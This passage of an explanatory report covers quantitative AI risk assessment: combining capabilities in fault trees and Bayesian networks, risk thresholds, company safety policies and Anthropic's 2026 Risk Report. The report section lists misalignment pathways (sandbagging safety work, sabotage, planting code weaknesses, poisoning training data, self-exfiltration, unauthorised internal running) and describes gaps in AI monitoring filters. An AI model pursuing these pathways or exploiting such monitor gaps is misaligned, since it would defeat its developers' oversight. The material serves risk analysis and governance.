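These are the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, and Murray and colleagues use both. The break-in is an AND case. Getting into just one employee's account would be an OR case, because the agent could use planning to run a long confidence trick, knowledge to exploit a flaw in the login page, or access to a shared folder where somebody has left the password.

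| Sources raised from 0.1 to 0.8 | Probability if the pathway needs all three | Added | Probability if any one is enough | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | | 0.271 | |
| One | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.838 | 0.567 |
| Two | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.964 | 0.126 |
| Three | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.992 | 0.028 |

When the pathway needs all three sources, the same improvement adds 64 times as much risk if it comes last as it does if it comes first, because the other two sources are no longer weak. When any one source is enough, the first improvement adds most of the risk and the last adds little. Adding the separate scores also fails in this case, because three scores of 0.567 add up to 1.7 and a probability can't exceed 1.

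Some routes exclude each other. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can send stolen data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB drive. Trying both would risk exposure. If the first method works 30% of the time and the second 50%, the thief's chance of success is between those figures, depending on which method he tends to choose, and not the 65% that the formula for alternatives would give.

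Both formulas also omit routes that nobody has thought of. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term to cover these, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

### Shared causes

The formulas are correct only if the steps or routes are independent, or if each probability already accounts for the outcomes of the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%. For a pathway with three necessary steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.125, but the true probability is 0.365, because an attacker who completes the first step is probably skilled and will probably complete the others. For three alternative routes, the formula gives 0.875 instead of the true 0.635, because an attacker who fails at one route will probably fail at the rest.

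A shared cause that helps at every step therefore makes the first formula's result too low and the second's too high. The assessor can correct the first by asking experts how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. In this example the answers would be 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, which multiply to 0.365.

The AI model is itself a shared cause. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. They report that most current risk models still assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". One reason is that accounting for dependence takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten quantities form 45.

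Murray and colleagues make each step conditional on the earlier ones. They expect an easier attack to attract more people, but they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be hard, with 10 people trying and 10% succeeding, or easy, with 30 trying and 50% succeeding. Multiplying the averages (20 people and 30%) predicts six successes, but the true average is eight.

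### A source's share of the risk

In the break-in example, there is no single answer to how much of the risk comes from one source, such as access. With access, planning and knowledge all high, lowering any one of them again would remove 0.448 of the 0.511 increase, or 88%, so the three shares would add up to 263%.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, produces shares that add up to 100%. The assessor lists every order in which the sources could have risen, records how much each source adds when it rises, and averages the results for each source. Three sources have six orders, and each source comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. When the pathway needs all three, each source's share is (0.007 + 0.056 + 0.448) / 3 = 0.170. When any one is enough, it is (0.567 + 0.126 + 0.028) / 3 = 0.240.

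This is a fair way to divide responsibility but a poor guide to safeguards, because a source's share can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Removing access from the break-in would lower the probability by 0.448, though its share is 0.170. In the account example, removing access would lower the probability by only 0.028, though its share is 0.240. Someone choosing a safeguard should calculate how much the probability falls when the source it targets is removed and the others stay as they are.

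The multiplier is more stable than the share. In a pathway that needs all three sources, raising access from 0.1 to 0.8 makes the harm eight times as likely, whatever the levels of planning and knowledge. An assessor can report that multiplier as long as they give the current probability next to it, because an eightfold increase from 0.001 warrants a different response than an eightfold increase from 0.064.

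Jackson and colleagues suggest also using Shapley values to check a risk model. If the ranking of the sources stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent, though it could still be wrong about the world.

### The interaction matrix

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a table, the Aspect Interaction Matrix, for finding combinations that an assessor would miss by studying each source alone. The assessor works through the table column by column and considers whether each pair together opens a pathway that neither would open alone, increases an existing risk, or changes its nature. If so, the assessor writes a new scenario and rates its severity and likelihood like any other. The step is optional, but the protocol they recommend for standard assessments includes it.

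The 43 sources in the published taxonomy form 903 pairs and 12,341 sets of three. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take about 150 hours to assess and the sets of three more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The assessor can instead compare the taxonomy's seven groups of sources, which form only 21 pairs. However, this would skip the 116 pairs of sources that belong to the same group, such as autonomy and situational awareness.

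For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to start from threats they know of or can imagine. Their example is a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. It could plan attacks that would be impossible for it to plan without all three. Checking pairs can miss such cases. For example, no two of Willison's three conditions are enough for data theft.

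Working backwards from the harm is often a quicker way to find these combinations. Engineers use fault trees to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. A tree for leaked data would put Willison's three conditions under one AND gate, so the assessor would find them without checking thousands of other combinations. The matrix is still useful for finding harms that nobody has named yet.

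Assessors can also discard combinations that are rare or unrealistic. Murray and colleagues left out amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. But a combination may be rare only because one necessary source has been missing until now. Experts told the researchers that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with an AI-powered worm. Before discarding a combination, an assessor should check whether the AI system supplies what was missing.

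### Reporting the highest level

The report card designed by Wisakanto and colleagues summarises scenario ratings by showing the highest risk level found in each group of sources and the highest level overall. They chose this rule because averaging would dilute the worst findings. For example, if one scenario is at level 8 and nineteen are at level 1, the average is 1.35.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores how risks add up. For example, twenty independent scenarios like the hospital outage might each have severity 2 and a yearly probability of 0.0009. Each has risk level 3, so the report card shows 3. But the chance that at least one happens in a year is 1 − 0.9991²⁰, or about 1.8%, which corresponds to level 5. Two such scenarios are enough to raise the combined level to 4, and twelve raise it to 5.

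The reported level also depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. An outage with a probability of 0.009 has risk level 4. If a more careful assessor splits it into ten separate routes with a probability of about 0.0009 each, the report card shows level 3, although the system has not changed.

An assessor who doesn't know how the scenarios are related can still put limits on the chance that at least one happens. It cannot be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of them all. For the twenty outages, it must lie between 0.0009 and 0.018. An assessor who uses the highest-level rule in effect reports the bottom of this range.

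At that bottom end, a single shared flaw would cause all twenty outages at once. The probability would be 0.0009, but the damage would be $10 billion instead of $500 million, giving severity 3 and risk level 4. The expected damage is $9 million a year whether the outages are independent or all happen together, but a loss large enough to overwhelm the people who have to deal with it is more likely if they happen together.

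A simple improvement would be to print the sum of the probabilities at each severity level next to the highest risk level. Wisakanto and colleagues already provide most of what this requires, because their second output counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and their third records the full reasoning. The assessor would first have to merge duplicates, because the taxonomy's categories overlap. The same outage may appear under both planning and tool use, and a sum would count it twice. Duplicates don't affect the highest risk level, which is a good reason to keep reporting it alongside the sum.

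A sum still covers only the scenarios somebody listed. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought many current methods may in practice give lower bounds on the risk. Such estimates can help people compare safeguards, but they are less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of how events influence one another. Each event is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the earlier example, the attacker's skill would be one node with arrows to all three steps. Before the attack, the chance of completing the second step is 0.5. The network updates this to 0.82 if the attacker completes the first step and to 0.18 if the attacker fails.

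Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks over plain fault trees because trees are worse at handling shared causes and uncertain estimates. They kept small trees as parts of the network and calculated any step shared by two routes only once, so that it would not count as two independent chances.

In a network, a node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which an expert would have to guess. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. When two quantities rise and fall together for unknown reasons, Touzet and colleagues suggest a *copula*, a mathematical function that links their probabilities without any assumption about which causes which.

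Researchers have only begun to use these networks for AI risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using them to find which capabilities and affordances are most likely to push a risk past an intolerable level, and describes the approach as underexplored. Murray and colleagues have applied it to their nine cyberattack scenarios, while Wisakanto and colleagues leave it for future work.

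Jackson and colleagues warn that describing a dependency can introduce new quantities so uncertain that the description no longer helps. A reasonable compromise is to include only the one or two causes that affect most of the steps, such as the attacker's skill and the model's general ability. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but the same result for which safeguard would help most, and that may be enough to make a decision.

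### What experiments have measured

Researchers have published few measurements of how sources combine, and the closest ones concern how well agents perform, not how much harm they could do. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a language model: tools, memory, an instruction to plan, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt to review its own work. The main tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

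A component's effect depended on the task and the model. On school mathematics, the small model solved 22% of problems with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and review, and 24% with all the components. On the document questions, adding review to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger version's from 0.369 to 0.441, although these figures come from single runs. The extra components made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model tested.

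Liu also found some support for adding scores. Adding a fixed value for each component explained about 92% of the variation in the small model's scores on the document questions, and including interactions between pairs of components made the predictions worse. Addition probably worked well largely because tools mattered so much, since combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. Addition can be a fair approximation when one component matters far more than the rest, but it is much less likely to work for an attack in which every step has to succeed.

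*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses a similar design, testing all 16 combinations of modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Neither study varied specialist knowledge or access to real networks, so they provide little evidence about how these combine with planning to cause harm.

AI testers could study this by running an agent on a simulated attack in eight set-ups, with planning, knowledge and access each set high or low. The order of the tests would matter if runs were scarce. With the numbers from the break-in example, an agent with only one source raised would have a 92% chance of failing all of its first ten runs, so a tester who raised the sources one at a time could easily conclude that each was harmless. With all three high, the tester would expect about five successes in ten runs, and could then lower each source in turn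 to see which ones the attack depends on.

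## Weighing capabilities in release decisions

A developer makes at least three decisions about a new model: whether to train it, whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it. Before training, assessors have only forecasts. Before internal use, they often have tests of unfinished versions, and before release they may also have evidence from weeks of internal use. For any of this evidence to affect a decision, somebody has to settle beforehand which results would lead the developer to add safeguards, wait or stop.

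### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most developers use capability thresholds, which means they add certain safeguards if a model can do a certain thing. A *risk threshold* instead limits the harm a company will accept, for example by setting a maximum expected damage per year.

Suppose a company will accept at most $5 million a year in extra damage from one type of cyberattack. In the invented example with ten attackers, AI added $11.5 million, so the company could not release that model as it stood. If filters stopped nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the increase would fall to about $1.2 million and the company could release it. If the company later published the weights, attackers could remove the filters, and the increase would return to $11.5 million, even though the model's score on a hacking test would be the same in all three cases.

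A risk threshold therefore accounts for attackers, safeguards and access, which a capability threshold usually leaves out. It also handles combinations better. In the break-in example, planning, knowledge and access each added little danger alone but a great deal together, so a model just below three capability thresholds could be more dangerous than one well above one of them.

The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. Different testers can repeat a capability test, whereas an estimate of $11.5 million depends on guesses about people who hide what they do. If the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter of that estimate to four times that estimate, the range is $2.9 million to $46 million, which includes the $5 million limit. A company under pressure to release could choose assumptions that bring the estimate below the limit, and outsiders would have trouble proving those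 assumptions wrong.

A company can also derive testable thresholds from the amount of risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state that amount as a probability and a severity, and then use a risk model to set thresholds that each pair an indicator of danger with the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. In the example, a model capable of the attack would need filters that stop at least 57% of attackers, plus a margin for error, to bring the estimate down from $11.5 million to $5 million. Testers could then check the model and the filters without redoing the whole estimate. Companies are far from doing this. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

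### What company policies require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic track overlapping capabilities but commit to different responses when a model reaches a threshold. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026. Two of these documents are more than a year old, so an assessor should check for revisions before relying on them.

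| Company | What it tracks | What makes a capability count | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" could open unprecedented ones | Safeguards before release at "High", and also during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Without safeguards, the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | A review of the safety case before release, and for AI research also before large-scale internal use |
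| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | A written definition for each, which may include how people use the system | Planned safeguards and a public analysis of the remaining risk; a promise to delay only in certain situations |

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on both a system's capabilities and its affordances. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. Restricting a model's access could therefore take it below the threshold without retraining. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Zvi finds this odd, although he understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

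In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one developer pauses alone, others with weaker protections may take the lead.

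Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

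A pause by one company alone could do more harm than good, but every company can make that argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. As a check, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve the decision when a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

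Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, with overall results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which has since revised its policy. The median was 18%. Risk identification, which includes risk modelling, had the lowest median, at 16%, followed by risk analysis and evaluation at 17%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for analysis and evaluation, so even the leading companies offer few good practices to copy in that area. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience.

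Even a precise policy does little if companies don't act on test results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and testing organisations. For 154 of 179 findings of significant risk (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, but outside assessors can't give credit for undisclosed fixes.

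### From threat model to overall judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment begins with a threat model in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets uses that access to do lasting damage. Zvi notes that this scenario leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code.

Anthropic divides this threat into eight pathways. A model might hold back effort across safety research or sabotage particular projects. It might plant weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to systems outside the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

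The company then defines the risk as the total harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It splits that total into three kinds of misalignment and multiplies three factors for each:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
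|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across a broad range of inputs | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in particular contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The structure is mathematical, but the entries are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied until a reader assigns them numbers. One reader might take the middle row to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and safeguards that miss 20% of the harm, which gives 0.2%. Another might take the same words to mean 5% and 40%, which gives 2%, ten times as much. Rough numerical bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues would have exposed the difference without implying much precision.

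Three more claims support the table: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment is low. Zvi rejects the second. Anthropic prepared its defences with those eight pathways in mind, so he thinks success against them reveals little about how it would cope with a surprise. He also doubts that safeguards would work against widespread misalignment that is still unknown, because by definition it has already escaped detection. This objection is strong against monitoring but weaker against barriers that don't depend on detection, such as limits on which systems a model can reach.

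Monitoring matters a great deal to the argument. According to Zvi, AI monitors read much of the work that agents do for Anthropic's staff, a filter then screens what they flag, and researchers review about 50 records a week by hand. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. An assessor needs to know what share of real problems the filter discards to judge the "fraction that safeguards fail to prevent", and these two cases suggest that the fraction could be large for some kinds of behaviour.

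Anthropic concluded that its claims would probably support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Zvi leans towards "medium". He points out that if the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the total risk can't be very low. He knows of no strict definitions for these ratings, so the two sides have no way to settle the disagreement.

Anthropic had its risk report reviewed, but the reviews had limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, which raised the concern that a company may improve the behaviour it measures without fixing the underlying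 problem. This criticism is useful, but a favourable review would have been weak evidence because Claude was the system being assessed.

Model 2 shows why internal use needs its own decision. Anthropic held a shorter review before its staff began using the model, and initially limited its use to settings with better controls. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so a policy that required assessment only before release would not have covered it.

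### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is a plausible major cause.

A dramatic speed-up means at least twice the rate of progress Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If more computing power and better methods together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold improvement.

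On 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the Risk Report, Anthropic changed this definition to settle how it applies when AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year because the easy improvements had run out, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, but under the revised definition the threshold has not been crossed.

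Anthropic argues that a steady overall pace may continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to how much the company depends on AI for its research, because that dependence could become very heavy while the overall pace stays the same.

To assess whether a model could replace its staff, Anthropic uses a test called CoBench, in which the model diagnoses the causes of problems the company has already solved. The test excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Diagnosing known problems is only part of research, so even a score of 85% would not prove that a model could replace them.

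Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold. It shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The models could have crossed it while the risk remained low because Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning. The company is most concerned about much faster progress, with a thousandfold to ten-billionfold improvement within a year.

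The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's policy classes a model as "highly capable" once it crosses the threshold. The company must then obtain a full external review if it heavily redacts the public report, and its promises to delay can come into effect. A low estimate of the current risk does not trigger either of these.

### The EU's rules on acceptable risk

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers systemic risk, a company completes a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It analyses the risks using scenarios, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identifying the risks.

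The company writes its own criteria for what risk is acceptable and has to justify them. The criteria include risk tiers, which the company defines by capabilities and may supplement with estimates of risk. For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate is useful before training, when the company still has time to build the safeguards.

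The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Under the Act as originally adopted, the Commission could enforce the duties of general-purpose AI providers from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting warned that the Commission's AI Office needed many more specialists, and recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

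Letting companies write their own criteria makes use of their knowledge of the models, but it also gives them a reason to be vague. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A broken promise to keep a specific probability below a specific number is much easier to detect than a broken promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by rejecting criteria that nobody can measure.

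### Limits on capabilities themselves

Most company policies require added safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Some proposals would have governments forbid certain capabilities or activities. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for an evidence-based discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

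The most specific limits in Microsoft's plan concern AI that builds better AI without meaningful human oversight. Safeguards would become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase, but people could still use AI in research they direct. Microsoft also wants legislators to give governments powers in advance to deal with other dangerous capabilities. Regulators would first demand information, tests or safeguards, and could go as far as restricting access to computing power.

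A limit on autonomous research is easier to enforce than a ban on an ability because it is partly a limit on affordances. For example, an inspector can check whether an agent has permission to start a training run much more easily than they can show that a model could not design one.

Any legal limit also depends on a measure, which can be poorly chosen. A general capability score leaves out what a system has permission to do. The share of research that AI performs is also inadequate alone, since 90% could be safe with careful human review and 50% could be dangerous without it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI performs, together with how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. This would make it harder to judge danger by the amount of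 automation alone. Regulators would still have to decide how much oversight is enough, and companies would have an incentive to improve the measured figures first.

### When to reopen an assessment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. It also promises one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These triggers suit new models better than changes to an existing model's setting, such as giving it more tools, which Anthropic could generally leave until the next regular report.

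The Code covers more kinds of change. Under the Code, companies choose trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, which can include changes in who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, and its affordances.

When a model is given new tools, the assessor should reconsider every pathway to harm that was ruled out because the model lacked access to something. The assessor also has to consider how the new tools combine with what the model can already do. For example, an email assistant that gains permission to open web pages may then meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

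Wider access changes the number of attempts and who makes them. If one conversation in 100,000 ends in a harmful error, 1,000 trial users with ten conversations a day will see one about every ten days. A million users would see 100 a day. The larger group is also more likely to include skilled attackers, so the error rate may rise too.

Better elicitation can draw more capability from a model than an earlier test measured, even if the developer has not changed the model. Assessors should therefore rerun important tests on models already in use, and keep the original set-up as a comparison so they can tell whether the method or the model has improved.

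Failures of safeguards call for the same response. The Next Web reported that Anthropic revised a judgement from February after discovering the gap in its biological filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, identifies the affected category as weapons of known types. The judgement changed because the earlier estimate had assumed a protection that was missing for some users, not because the models had become more capable.

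A model needs a new assessment before its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The assessor should not count the developer's filters or refusal training as safeguards, and should allow for improvements in tools and elicitation over the years people may keep using the model.
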